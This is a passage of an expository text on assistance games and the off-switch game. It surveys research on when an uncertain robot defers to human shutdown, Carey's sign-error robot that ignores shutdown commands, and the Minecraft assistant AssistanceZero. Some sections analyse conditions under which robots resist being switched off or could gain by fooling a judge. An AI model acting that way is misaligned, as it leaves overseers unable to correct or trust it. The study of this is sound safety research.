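In the games so far, the robot infers from the human's actions which goal to pursue. She may also need to tell it to stop, and a robot with almost any goal has some reason to resist, because it can't finish its task once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether the robot's uncertainty about the reward removes that reason.

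Their game is a small CIRL game built around one possible action, such as booking a flight. The human knows the action's value to her, $U$, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot moves first. It can act without consulting her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Being off is worth 0. The robot has no built-in rule that makes it obey, so it waits only if it expects more value from waiting than from either other option.

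### What waiting is worth

Suppose the robot thinks $U$ is equally likely to lie anywhere between −40 and 60. Acting at once is worth 10 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a perfect human allows the action whenever $U$ is positive. This happens 60% of the time, with an average value of 30, so waiting is worth $0.6 \times 30 = 18$. Waiting is worth 8 more than acting at once because the human blocks the action in the other 40% of cases, where its average value would have been −20.

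In general, let $\pi^H(U)$ be the probability that the human allows an action worth $U$. The robot's incentive to wait is the difference between waiting and the better of its other two options:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi^H(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}.$$

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that $\Delta$ is never negative when the human is rational, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot can be quite confident that the action is good and still prefer to wait, because it will learn from the human's decision whether $U$ is above or below zero. This value of information is also why the robot in the study gained by watching one more book before it committed itself.

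Her decision has this value only because it depends on $U$. If a faulty switch turned the robot off at random half the time, waiting would be worth 5, and the robot would do better to act.

### Human mistakes and robot certainty

Now let the human choose the worse option with probability $e$, whatever is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) studies the game with this kind of human. Waiting is then worth

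$$18(1-e) - 8e = 18 - 26e.$$

This exceeds 10 only if $e$ is below 8/26, or about 0.31. With a less reliable human, the robot acts without asking.

The threshold falls as the robot becomes more certain. In the table below, the average value of the action is always 10 and only the spread of the robot's belief changes.

| Robot's belief about U | Acting | Waiting for a perfect human | Highest error rate at which waiting pays |
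|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18.00 | 0.31 |
| −20 to 40 | 10 | 13.33 | 0.20 |
| −10 to 30 | 10 | 11.25 | 0.10 |
| 0 to 20 | 10 | 10.00 | 0 |

In the last row, the robot doesn't know $U$ exactly, but it is sure that the action does no harm. A human who never made mistakes would always allow the action, so waiting gains nothing, and any chance of human error makes waiting worse than acting. The same holds for a robot that is certain of the exact value.

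Under the exponential human model, the human makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. With $\beta = 0.1$ and the widest belief in the table, she errs about 14% of the time, but mostly when $U$ is close to zero. Waiting is worth 16.5, compared with 14.4 if she erred at that same overall rate whatever the value of $U$.

For a belief in the shape of a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues split the incentive into two parts:

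$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{d\pi^H}{dU}\right] - |\mu|\Pr(C).$$

The derivative measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action as the action gets better, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. Their example of a negative $\Delta$ is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what it should do, and whether the toddler pressed a big red button would have little to do with how well the car was driving.

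A robot that is too uncertain can defer when acting would be better. Suppose $U$ lies between 0 and 20, but the designer programs in a range from −40 to 60, and the human errs 20% of the time. The robot waits because it expects 12.8, but waiting earns 8 on average, while acting would have earned 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulations, where the robot earned most when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty reduced its reward more when it had more actions to choose from.

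Uncertainty alone does not make a robot correctable. The literal block-building robot was also uncertain, but nothing the human could do carried enough information to change its choice.

### Robots that keep only a best guess

A robot that plans with a single estimate of the reward function, as the robot in the navigation experiment did, in effect treats that estimate as certain. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) examines how this affects deference. In a signalling game, a player with private information sends a message to another player, who then acts on it. Here the human sends the robot a list of comparisons, such as which of two amounts of butter makes a better risotto. The robot learns from the list and then decides whether to make a new recipe, do nothing or let the human choose.

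The human has bounded rationality, meaning that she chooses well only within the limits of her abilities. Benavoli and colleagues model this by adding random noise to the value she sees in each option, so, as in the exponential model, she errs mostly when two options are nearly as good. They proved the following results for deferring to her:

| | Robot is certain | Robot is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
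| Human is perfectly rational | As good as any other choice | Always optimal |
| Human has bounded rationality | Never optimal | Optimal if the robot is uncertain enough for her level of noise |

The original off-switch game has the same pattern, but its robot starts with an unexplained belief, while this robot gets its uncertainty from the data. The results also hold for a human who can't tell two options apart when their values are close.

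Benavoli and colleagues then ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept only the most probable utility function never deferred, as the theorem guarantees. Three others kept a probability distribution over utility functions, calculated with different degrees of accuracy. All three sometimes deferred, and they made similar decisions. Their similarity is the more useful finding for a designer, because it suggests that even a rough posterior preserves most of the incentive to defer.

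Asking may also reduce utility. In the example with $U$ between −40 and 60, an uncertain robot would give up as much as 8 units of utility to consult a human who makes no mistakes. A certain robot would give up none, so if asking reduces utility at all, it never defers, even to that human.

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) singles out three assumptions as important to the original result, namely that feedback is free, the human is rational, and the game lasts one round. In a longer game, a robot that is off can't learn or help in later rounds. Suppose those rounds are worth 20 to the human, but she considers only the action in front of her. She switches the robot off in 40% of cases and so loses an average of 8, which cancels the whole gain from waiting. If she took the later rounds into account, she would switch it off less readily, and waiting would again be worthwhile.

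### What obedience costs

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at every step and then decides whether to follow it. Suppose the robot in the example is ordered to stop. If the human errs 20% of the time, the action's expected value falls from 10 to about −6, so the robot should stop. If she errs 40% of the time, the expected value is still 5, so the robot should go ahead. The threshold is an error rate of 0.31, as before, because waiting for an order to stop is worthwhile only if the robot would follow it.

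Milli and colleagues proved that a robot with a correct model, acting on the mean of its posterior, earns at least as much reward as one that obeys every order, and earns more unless the human is perfectly rational. As the robot learns what the human wants, it becomes less obedient, until it follows only the orders that are best for her. The robot takes longer to learn from an erratic human than from a careful one, but the erratic human eventually gains more from it.

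They also considered a robot that has no prior and acts on the maximum-likelihood estimate, the $\theta$ that makes the orders so far most probable. If any other robot that infers rewards from orders would follow the human's first order, this one does too. A wrong rationality coefficient doesn't change its behavior, because the coefficient affects the scale of the estimated reward but not which action is best. A wrong coefficient can change the Bayesian robot's behavior, because it determines how easily an order outweighs the prior.

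This is consistent with Benavoli and colleagues, whose robot with a single estimate never defers. A single estimate can lead a robot to follow an order it has already heard, but gives it no reason to wait for one.

### When the robot's model leaves out the truth

All these calculations assume that the robot's prior includes the truth and that its model of the human is right. Suppose someone tells a cleaning robot to stop because a child is asleep, but the robot's reward function has features only for dirt and time. No weights on those features make stopping the best action, so the robot has to treat the order as a mistake.

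Milli and colleagues simulated this kind of error with a robot that used the maximum-likelihood estimate. The robot was less obedient than it should have been when its model lacked features that mattered to the human, and it could earn less reward than a robot that obeyed blindly. Adding irrelevant features made it more obedient than it was with the correct model, but it eventually earned as much reward as with that model. Milli and colleagues recommend erring towards models with too many features.

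They also gave the robot a way to detect that features were missing. It obeyed the first ten orders without question, then checked what proportion of them it would have followed if each had been the first it heard. If the proportion was too low, it kept obeying. This robot earned more than the original when features were missing, and as much when none were.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which uncertainty provides no protection. The human's reward parameter $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A safe action is worth 1. A risky action is worth 2 if $\theta = 0$ and −50 if $\theta = 1$. In 10% of cases, the programmer has made a sign error, so the robot calculates that the risky action is worth 54 when $\theta = 1$.

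The faulty robot is as uncertain about $\theta$ as the working one, but it prefers the risky action either way, since 2 and 54 are both more than 1, so no order can change its choice. A shutdown command doesn't help either, because the faulty robot calculates that continuing is better than stopping. In 5% of all games the robot is faulty and $\theta$ is 1, and the resulting loss averages 2.5 per game over all games. The human can never earn more than 2 in a game, so she loses overall whatever she does.

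The theorems on deference don't apply here, because they require a correct posterior. More evidence about $\theta$ would not help, since the error is in the function that turns $\theta$ into reward. A wrong prior can cause the same problem. For example, a robot that wrongly assumes $U$ is between 0 and 20 will interpret every attempt to switch it off as a mistake.

Carey then let the designer program the robot to obey shutdown commands regardless of its calculations. The human can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it starts the risky one. The human earns 1 with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one, for an average of 0.9.

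The example is artificial and does not show how common such errors are. Carey argues more broadly that a shutdown button is meant for when everything else has failed, so it should not depend on the whole prior and reward function being right. A robot that was uncertain about everything that could matter would satisfy the theorems, but exact Bayesian reasoning over so many possibilities is intractable, and the necessary approximations may introduce errors.

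The test that Milli and colleagues propose would detect some of these errors but not all. Carey imagines a robot that stores a good action and a bad one under the same label, so it can't tell them apart. The robot predicts the human's choices perfectly, passes the test and then carries out the bad action every time. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, but leaves open how to design a robot that has no incentive to interfere with the module.

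### When the robot has nothing left to learn

Deference may be temporary even if the prior is good, since uncertainty shrinks as the robot learns. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) attributes this objection to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which raised it against the approach of Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. Once the robot has learned all it can from people, it no longer gains by deferring to their decisions. In the table above, a robot that keeps learning moves from the first row to the last.

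The incentive to defer can also disappear earlier if the robot expects to learn from another source. Suppose the human errs 10% of the time, so that waiting is worth 15.4. If the robot could find out $U$ by itself, it would act only when $U$ was positive, which would be worth 18. Waiting would then be better only if finding out reduced the robot's payoff by more than 2.6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their game, in which the human's decision is the only source of information. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still lists the absence of other sources as a condition for deference, along with a well-calibrated robot and a sufficiently rational human.

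The danger of full updating depends on what the robot has learned. If its prior included the truth and its model of the human was right, it ends up knowing what the human wants. A robot that correctly believes $U$ is 15 should go ahead, and a human who mistakenly stopped it would lose 15. If the prior excluded the truth or the model was wrong, the robot may be just as confident that $U$ is 15 when it is −30. The objection is therefore largely Carey's problem at a later stage, when the robot has gathered all its evidence and further correction no longer affects it.

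This reply reassures only people who expect designers to find a good prior and a good model of the human. Many people want an off switch because they doubt that designers will. The objection shows that reward uncertainty can't serve as a backup when the value learning has gone wrong.

Making part of the uncertainty permanent doesn't solve the problem. If no observation can reduce the robot's uncertainty, the human's use of the switch can't either, so the robot averages over the possibilities, as it did in the deployment phase of the office game, and acts as though $U$ were 10. Some uncertainty about people is permanent in this way, because behaviour alone can't separate what they want from how irrational they are.

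### When each side knows something different

The human in the original game knows everything the robot knows and also knows $U$. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) studied a version where each player has some private information, and found that even a robot with a correct model, working for a perfectly rational human, should sometimes act without asking.

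In their example, a robot has obtained some code to delete a user's files. The user knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the robot knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

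If the robot always waits for permission, the user learns nothing about the code from being asked. Her best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0, which is worth 1 on average. The players do better if the robot runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code. The user then knows that any code she is asked about is modern, so she can refuse it on version 1.0, where it would crash her computer. This policy is worth 1.75.

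If the robot could tell her the type of code, she could make the right decision in all four cases. Always waiting would then be worth 2 and would be optimal again. More generally, Garber and colleagues proved that the robot can always defer without loss if the human knows everything it knows or it can tell her all of it. If the robot knows everything the human knows, it never needs to defer.

Between these extremes, the effects of information are hard to predict. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the user at first sees only whether hers is version 1 or version 2, and the robot's best policy is always to ask. If she can also tell version 1.0 from 1.1, the average reward rises from 1 to 1.33, but the robot should now ask about only one of the two types of code. Better communication can also reduce deference. Garber and colleagues built games in which giving the robot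 one extra message to send changes its best policy from always waiting to almost never waiting.

They found similar effects with a human who draws no conclusions from the fact that the robot has asked. Giving such a human more information can even lower the reward.

In these games, the human gets more reward when the robot defers less, so less deference is not obviously a problem. Garber and colleagues reply that the reward function may not capture everything she cares about. If so, a policy that earns more of the stated reward by asking less often may be worse for her.

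*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) analyses a related case in which asking has a drawback. If the robot asks only when its proposal is bad, the human can infer from the question that the proposal is bad. If it also asks about good proposals, she can't tell which are good and may stop a good one. According to *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023), a CIRL robot respects shutdown requests under certain conditions, one of which is that it knows what the human has observed. The robot with the code does not meet that condition.

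In the game with one robot, a less rational human gives the robot less reason to ask for guidance. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, studied two robots that could each act or ask a human. They found that when the robots were unsure whether their interests conflicted, one of them sometimes became more willing to ask as the human became less rational.

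### Deference as a separate objective

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes to reward deference directly, so that it no longer depends on what the robot knows. The robot has five objectives, in order of priority:

1. Wait for the human's decision.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid actions with large or irreversible side effects.
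5. Do the task.

Each objective has a weight, and the weights are far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for a failure to defer. Suppose the robot had only the first and last objectives, and the task was worth between −60 and 60. It scores +1 for waiting and −1 for anything else, with a weight of 61. Acting instead of waiting then loses the robot 122 points, while the most it could gain on the task is 120, so it always waits, whether or not it is certain about $U$.

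Nayebi proved that, with suitable weights, the best policy in a single round is to wait, leave the switch alone, tell the truth and pursue the task within those limits. This holds however information is divided between the players and however often the human makes mistakes. In the file example, the robot would always ask. Nayebi's version of the game also allows messages, so the robot could tell the user which type of code it had, and she could earn the full 2.

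The drawback of this approach is that the robot defers even when it shouldn't. If the human errs 40% of the time in the original example, waiting is worth 7.6 and acting is worth 10, but the robot waits anyway. Nayebi also proved that deference and benefit are logically independent, so a robot can be perfectly deferential and still do harm on average. To guarantee that the human doesn't lose on average, Nayebi has to assume that the human switches the robot off whenever she expects the action to be worse than stopping, and that stopping is not harmful on average.

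Designers would also have to specify or learn the five objectives correctly. Nayebi shows that small errors in learning them lead to only a small probability of failure, but a sign error in the first objective, like the one in Carey's example, would be too large for this result to cover. Nayebi also extends the guarantees to longer tasks and to robots that create copies of themselves. The advantage of this approach is that engineers can check a rule for waiting more easily than a complete account of what someone wants.

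A robot can rank its objectives and still be uncertain about the reward. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for using both, and models shutdown as an assistance game in which the human sends her command together with her preferences. With non-Archimedean utilities, no amount of a lower-ranked good can make up for losing a higher-ranked one. Nayebi's robot would also still need a belief about $\theta$ to decide which action to propose, though it no longer needs one to decide whether to wait.

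## A building assistant in Minecraft: beliefs over very many goals

A robot can easily keep a belief about $\theta$ when the human wants one of two dishes, but someone building a house could have any of an enormous number of designs in mind. Laidlaw and colleagues studied this problem in Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of cubes. Their assistant helps a person build a house without seeing the plan.

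The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types, including air. Players can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. Placing and breaking require a location, and placing also requires a block type, so there are over 20,000 possible actions, although most are impossible at any moment. The reward parameter $\theta$ is the finished house. Both players gain 1 whenever either correctly places or removes a block, and lose 1 for each mistake. The houses come from a collection that people built in Minecraft for an earlier study, and Laidlaw and colleagues kept some back for testing.

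This game has over $10^{400}$ possible goals, whereas earlier work on assistance games considered fewer than 20. An exact belief update requires the likelihood of each human action under every goal. A computer checking a billion billion goals per second since the universe began would have covered fewer than $10^{36}$. A formula could replace this enumeration if the houses people build followed a simple mathematical rule, but nobody knows of one.

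### Learning a belief from simulated games

Laidlaw and colleagues instead train a neural network to predict the goal, as part of a method they call AssistanceZero. At the start of each training game, the computer draws a house from the collection, and a simulated human who knows the house starts to build it. The network predicts the house from the history of the game so far. Training then adjusts the network to give the true house a higher probability.

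Guessing in this way approximates Bayes' theorem, as the red-book example shows. With the same likelihoods of 0.88 and 0.5, and 500 simulated games for each goal, the human puts a red book with the other red ones in about 440 of the "by colour" games and 250 of the "off the floor" games. The goal is therefore "by colour" in 440 of the 690 games with this action, or 64%. A network trained on these games does best by predicting 0.64, the posterior that Bayes' theorem gave.

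In the Minecraft game, the collection of houses provides the prior and the simulated human provides the likelihood. If either is wrong, the learned belief will be wrong too. The belief may also be wrong in situations that were rare in training.

The network cannot list $10^{400}$ probabilities, so for each location it predicts how likely each block type is to be there in the finished house. This takes only 11,000 numbers, but it leaves out how the blocks depend on each other. If a wall will be either all stone or all wood, the network can give each block an even chance of being stone, but it cannot show that the blocks will match. This does little harm, because the reward for placing a block depends only on what belongs in that location. Once the human places a wooden block, the network can use the new history to predict wood for the rest of the wall.

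Many assistants will have no collection of finished goals to learn from. In *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, Shah proposes deriving the prior instead from how people have left their surroundings. An intact vase on a table, for example, is evidence that they do not want it knocked over. A robot that only maximised a reward inferred this way would tend to leave everything as it was, so Shah uses the inference as a starting belief, which the robot updates as it interacts with people.

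### Planning with predicted goals and actions

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by combining a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. Malik and colleagues had used the same kind of search in their small kitchens. A chess program can work out exactly what each move leads to. The building assistant can't, because the next state depends on what the human does and the reward depends on the hidden house. Its network therefore has four outputs:

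- a policy, which rates the assistant's possible actions;
- a value, which estimates the total reward still to come;
- a prediction of the finished house;
- a prediction of the human's next action.

The policy and value outputs come from AlphaZero, and Laidlaw and colleagues added the two predictions. Each simulation in the search goes through these steps:

1. Choose the assistant action with the highest search score.
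2. Draw a human action from the network's prediction.
3. Work out the new arrangement of blocks, and estimate the reward by averaging over the predicted house.
4. Repeat until the search reaches a history it has not visited before. Take the network's estimate of that history's value and use it to update the estimates for the actions that led there.

The score in the first step is

$$Q(h,a) + c\,\pi(a \mid h)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(h)}}{1+N(h,a)}.$$

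Here $h$ is the history, and $Q(h,a)$ is the average result of action $a$ in the simulations so far. $N(h,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried $a$ from $h$, and $N(h)$ is the total for all actions from $h$. The second term favours actions that have high probability under the policy but that the search has seldom tried, and $c$ sets the weight of this term.

Suppose the search evaluates placing a stone block in an empty location, and the finished house has either stone or nothing there. If the probability of stone is $p$, the expected reward for placing the block is $p - (1-p) = 2p-1$. With $p = 0.4$, the expected reward is −0.2, so the assistant should leave the location empty. If the human then builds the matching part of the roof and $p$ rises to 0.9, the expected reward becomes 0.8. The search can account for such changes because it adds each simulated human action to the history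 before predicting the house again.

It also estimates the reward differently for each player's actions. For a human action, it uses the belief after the action, because a human who knows the plan is more likely to place blocks that belong in it. For the assistant's own action, it can use the belief from before, because that action gives no evidence about the house.

The network needs a memory of the game. When Laidlaw and colleagues removed it, the assistant's contribution to the house fell from about 25% to nothing. They also discouraged the network from changing its past predictions too much, because it tended to overfit to the most recent houses. Without this, the contribution was 18%, but each figure has a margin of error of about 5 points.

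As Ananthakrishnan and colleagues point out, AssistanceZero works in practice but has no guarantee of optimality.

### A simulated human to practise with

The assistant needs a simulated human to practise with, and Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight. They measured how well each one predicted the actions of real people, and how quickly it built houses alone. Four of them show the pattern:

| Human model | Prediction error (cross-entropy) | House completed after 10 minutes |
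|---|---|---|
| Noisy reward maximiser | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation of people | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | | 80% |

If cross-entropy is in natural logarithms, as is usual, an error of 1.98 means that the model typically gave people's actual choices a probability of about 14%. An error of 12.23 corresponds to about 1 in 200,000, which is worse than choosing at random from all 20,000 actions. The noisy reward maximiser approximates the exponential human model, so this is a poor result for that model. One likely reason is that people can build a house in many equally good orders, and a trained policy may learn just one.

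The imitation model learned from only 18 building sessions by five people. It predicted individual actions best but built too slowly, probably because its small errors accumulated. The model with planning starts from the actions the imitation model predicts and uses tree search to favour those that earn more reward. Laidlaw and colleagues adjusted the balance between imitation and search until the model built about as fast as real people, and used this model for their main comparison. They also tested each assistant with simulated humans it had not trained with. Assistants trained with the two purely reward-based models did worst.

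The chosen model plans as if the assistant will do nothing, so its planning includes no teaching. Some teaching may still come from the imitation data, since a human assistant took part in half of the sessions. An assistant trained with this model is closer to the literal robot than to the pragmatic one.

### Results in simulation and with people

Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with three other ways to train an assistant. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learns by trial and error without separately predicting the goal. The "autocomplete" assistant learned from 10,000 simulated building sessions, with the goal hidden, to predict the human's next action. It acts when its confidence in a prediction is high, and resembles coding tools such as GitHub Copilot. The fine-tuned assistant started from the autocomplete network and learned to imitate an expert human assistant.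 Developers of language models use a similar step before RLHF.

| Simulated human | Assistant | House completed | Human building actions | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | None | 70.8% | 200 | |
| Imitation | PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Imitation | Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Imitation | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| Imitation with planning | None | 90.0% | 245 | |
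| Imitation with planning | Autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation with planning | Fine-tuned | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Imitation with planning | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

PPO's failure shows why it helps to learn the goal separately. Early in training, most blocks that the assistant places are wrong, so the easiest thing for it to learn is to place none. The shared reward also depends on the human's actions, which makes it harder to determine which of the assistant's actions were useful. PPO improved when Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. They warn that this change could be dangerous, because it gives an assistant an incentive to stop the human from acting so that it can do the work itself.

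AssistanceZero saved the planning human 66 actions, or 27%. The comparison with the fine-tuned assistant is uneven, because that assistant had only nine sessions of expert help to imitate, while AssistanceZero practised for about 8 million steps of simulated play. Laidlaw and colleagues did try 540 combinations of training settings for the fine-tuned assistant. The extra practice is partly a real advantage of AssistanceZero's approach, because a simulated human can supply it without limit. But the result does not show how well imitation would work with more expert data.

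The experiment has no RLHF assistant because annotators would have had to compare single actions. More than half of these are usually movements, and Laidlaw and colleagues doubted that anyone could judge whether a step left was more helpful than a step up.

They then had 16 people test three assistants: AssistanceZero, the fine-tuned network and an expert human player. Each participant built the same house five times, first for practice, then once alone and once with each assistant, in a varied order. Participants did not know which assistant they had. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the helpfulness of the fine-tuned network at 1.7, AssistanceZero at 3.1 and the human expert at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone (one-sided $p < 0.05$).

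Participants were impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. In one case it built the walls too high, and when the human broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. Nobody had programmed this behaviour. It follows from the assistant's belief about the whole house, which makes one broken block evidence about the height of the wall.

The study was small, and its participants had an easy task. They saw the house as a transparent blueprint and had already built it once, so they knew exactly what they wanted. Someone designing a house while building it would give the assistant less reliable evidence, and a fixed $\theta$ would describe them less well.

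### Asking when the answer matters

The usual alternative to an assistance game is to learn a reward function from human feedback and then train a system to maximise it, as in RLHF. Shah, Freire and colleagues argued against separating the two steps in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), and Rohin Shah explained their argument on the podcast TalkRL.

In one of their examples, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She may want apple, blueberry or cherry, which all have the same crust. Suppose that the robot thinks the fillings are equally likely, that the crust takes an hour, and that filling and baking take another hour. Alice will be home in an hour. The right pie is worth 1 to her and a wrong one 0, and the value falls by 0.2 for each hour the pie takes beyond two.

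| Plan | Pie ready | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the filling and start now | In 2 hours | 0.33 |
| Wait for Alice, ask her, then start | In 3 hours | 0.80 |
| Make the crust, ask Alice, then add the filling | In 2 hours | 1.00 |

A system that asks questions and bakes in separate stages can guess or ask before it starts, but it cannot form the best plan because it can't ask questions while baking. In an assistance game, asking is an action like any other, so the robot can plan to ask when it becomes useful.

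The best plan would stay the same even if the crust didn't suit every pie. If cherry needed a different crust, the robot would have to start again a third of the time and would then deliver the pie an hour late. With no penalty for the wasted crust, the plan would still be worth $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.8$, or about 0.93.

Combining the two stages also keeps a robot from asking pointless questions. A robot whose task is to learn Alice's reward function might ask when she likes to have dinner, what colour she would paint her house and where she would hide if Martians landed, since all of these questions concern $\theta$. A robot in an assistance game asks only if the answer might change what it does. It would ask about the filling, because the answer raises the value of the pie from 0.33 to 1, but it would have no reason to ask about Martians unless a landing were likely.

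The robot can also learn without asking. In another of Shah's examples, it loads the dishwasher while Alice collects ingredients, infers that she is baking and gets out the mixing bowl. Similarly, the Minecraft assistant can dig the foundation once the human has outlined it, long before it has enough evidence to help with the roof.

Reward learning is a special case of an assistance game in which all the communication comes before any action. The office game had this form, and the robot lost nothing by averaging its rewards and then planning as usual. The advantages of assistance therefore depend on the robot having something useful to do before it finishes learning.

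### The case for learning the reward first

Shah acknowledges that the argument concerns optimal agents and leaves open how to build them. In practice, the simpler pipeline, which learns a reward function from comparisons, avoids much of the difficulty because developers only have to model how people compare two results. Training in an assistance game requires a model of everything a user might do in response to the assistant, including responses to its mistakes. A learned reward function is also easier to examine, since developers can test its scores on examples before any system acts on them.

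The argument also applies less directly to RLHF than it appears to. Shah distinguishes how developers train a system from what the trained system does. Human feedback can train a system to behave like a good assistant, for example if annotators judge whole conversations and prefer those where the model asked a useful question. Laidlaw and colleagues object that RLHF usually compares only the last message, but this limit comes from the choice of data, and they cite a 2024 version that covers several turns.

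Training in an assistance game does not guarantee that the resulting system reasons as the theory describes. Many different networks could produce the rewarded behaviour in the training games, some by acting on a belief about the goal and others through habits that happen to work there. AssistanceZero predicts what the house will look like, and developers can inspect that prediction. But when Laidlaw and colleagues turned off the search, the assistant did just as well, building 27.3% of the house, so the policy can choose actions without using the prediction. The results on deference in the off-switch game assume a robot that acts on its belief. A policy that has only learned to behave like such a robot may not defer in situations unlike those it trained on.

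### Approximate beliefs from mixed feedback

Goal prediction worked in Minecraft because a simulator could supply millions of examples with known goals. Variational inference approximates a posterior without such examples. It starts with a family of simple distributions and finds the member $q$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{R \sim q}\big[\log p(D \mid R)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(R)\,\|\,p(R)\big).$$

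The first term is high when the reward functions that are likely under $q$ make the data $D$ probable. The second term penalises $q$ for moving away from the prior. If no feedback concerns a particular action, the first term does not depend on that action's reward, so the distribution for that reward stays close to the prior and the reward remains uncertain.

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to learn from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and emergency stops. It gives each type of feedback its own likelihood and multiplies the likelihoods together. If a demonstration is twice as probable under one reward function as under another, and a stop is three times as probable, together they raise the odds of the first reward function over the second sixfold. Developers do not have to weight each type by hand.

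The likelihood of a stop shows how such a model works. At each step, the probability that the human intervenes is

$$1 - \exp\Big(-\lambda \sum_{t=1}^{\tau} \rho^{\tau-t}\,\Delta_t\Big),$$

where $\Delta_t$ is the value lost by the action at step $t$, $\rho$ makes older mistakes count for less, and $\lambda$ measures how strict the human is. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.9$, a single action that loses 0.4 leads to a stop with probability 0.18. After three such actions in a row, the probability is 0.42. A stop is therefore evidence that recent actions were bad, though not about which action would have been right.

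One network computes the mean and variance of the reward for each action in each state. Another estimates the action-values, so the method does not have to solve a planning problem for every candidate reward function. On small grid tasks, the method did about as well as or better than a sampling method of the kind Ramachandran and Amir introduced, and it took less than five seconds compared with about 155.

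Combining all four types of feedback gave the best or nearly the best results on four of six tasks. At landing a simulated spacecraft, however, the combination scored 93.5 while demonstrations alone scored 115.7, on a scale where 100 is the score of a policy trained on the true reward. When Baur and colleagues kept the total amount of feedback on the grids fixed, one informative type often did better than a mixture.

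Developers still set the weights indirectly, because each likelihood depends on how noisy they assume the human is. Baur and colleagues tested what happens when one of these assumptions is wrong. On two grid tasks, the combined method kept at least 90% of its performance when the comparisons, ratings or stops were noisier than assumed or followed a different pattern. When the demonstrations were noisier than assumed, it kept only 38% to 50%. Extra kinds of feedback can thus compensate for some errors in the human model, but not for errors about demonstrations, the most influential kind.

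A program generated all the feedback in these experiments. The method also follows the two-stage pipeline, since Baur and colleagues train a policy on the learned reward and do not yet use the uncertainty to decide what to ask. The mean reward is enough for a policy that will learn nothing more, but the variance would become useful if the system could ask questions or defer.

### Assistance games for language models

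In *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment*, Cai, Yuan and colleagues (2025) apply variational inference to text. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the reward for each token has a bell-curve distribution. Rewarding each token gives the model more detailed feedback than RLHF, which usually assigns one reward to a complete response. Cai and colleagues report better results than standard reward models and direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

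Their posterior describes one reward function for the whole dataset. An assistant needs a belief about what the current user wants, which may differ from what annotators liked on average. For this purpose, Laidlaw and colleagues propose an assistance game in which the actions are chat messages and $\theta$ describes a task that only the user knows. One language model plays the user, and another judges at the end whether the assistant completed the task. Because the reward comes at the end of the conversation, the assistant gains by asking questions when the task is unclear. If the task is programming and $\theta$ is a set of tests, some tests can be hidden even from the user, which gives the assistant a reason to fix errors that the user would never notice.

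Laidlaw and colleagues present this as future work. It would remove the incentive to fool the user, but the assistant could still gain by fooling the judge. They expect a judge to be harder to deceive if it is as capable as the assistant and knows the task. The simulated user is the other weak point. In Minecraft, the human models that maximised reward predicted people badly and produced the worst assistants. A language model simulating the user could cause a similar problem if it describes goals more clearly or patiently than real people do.

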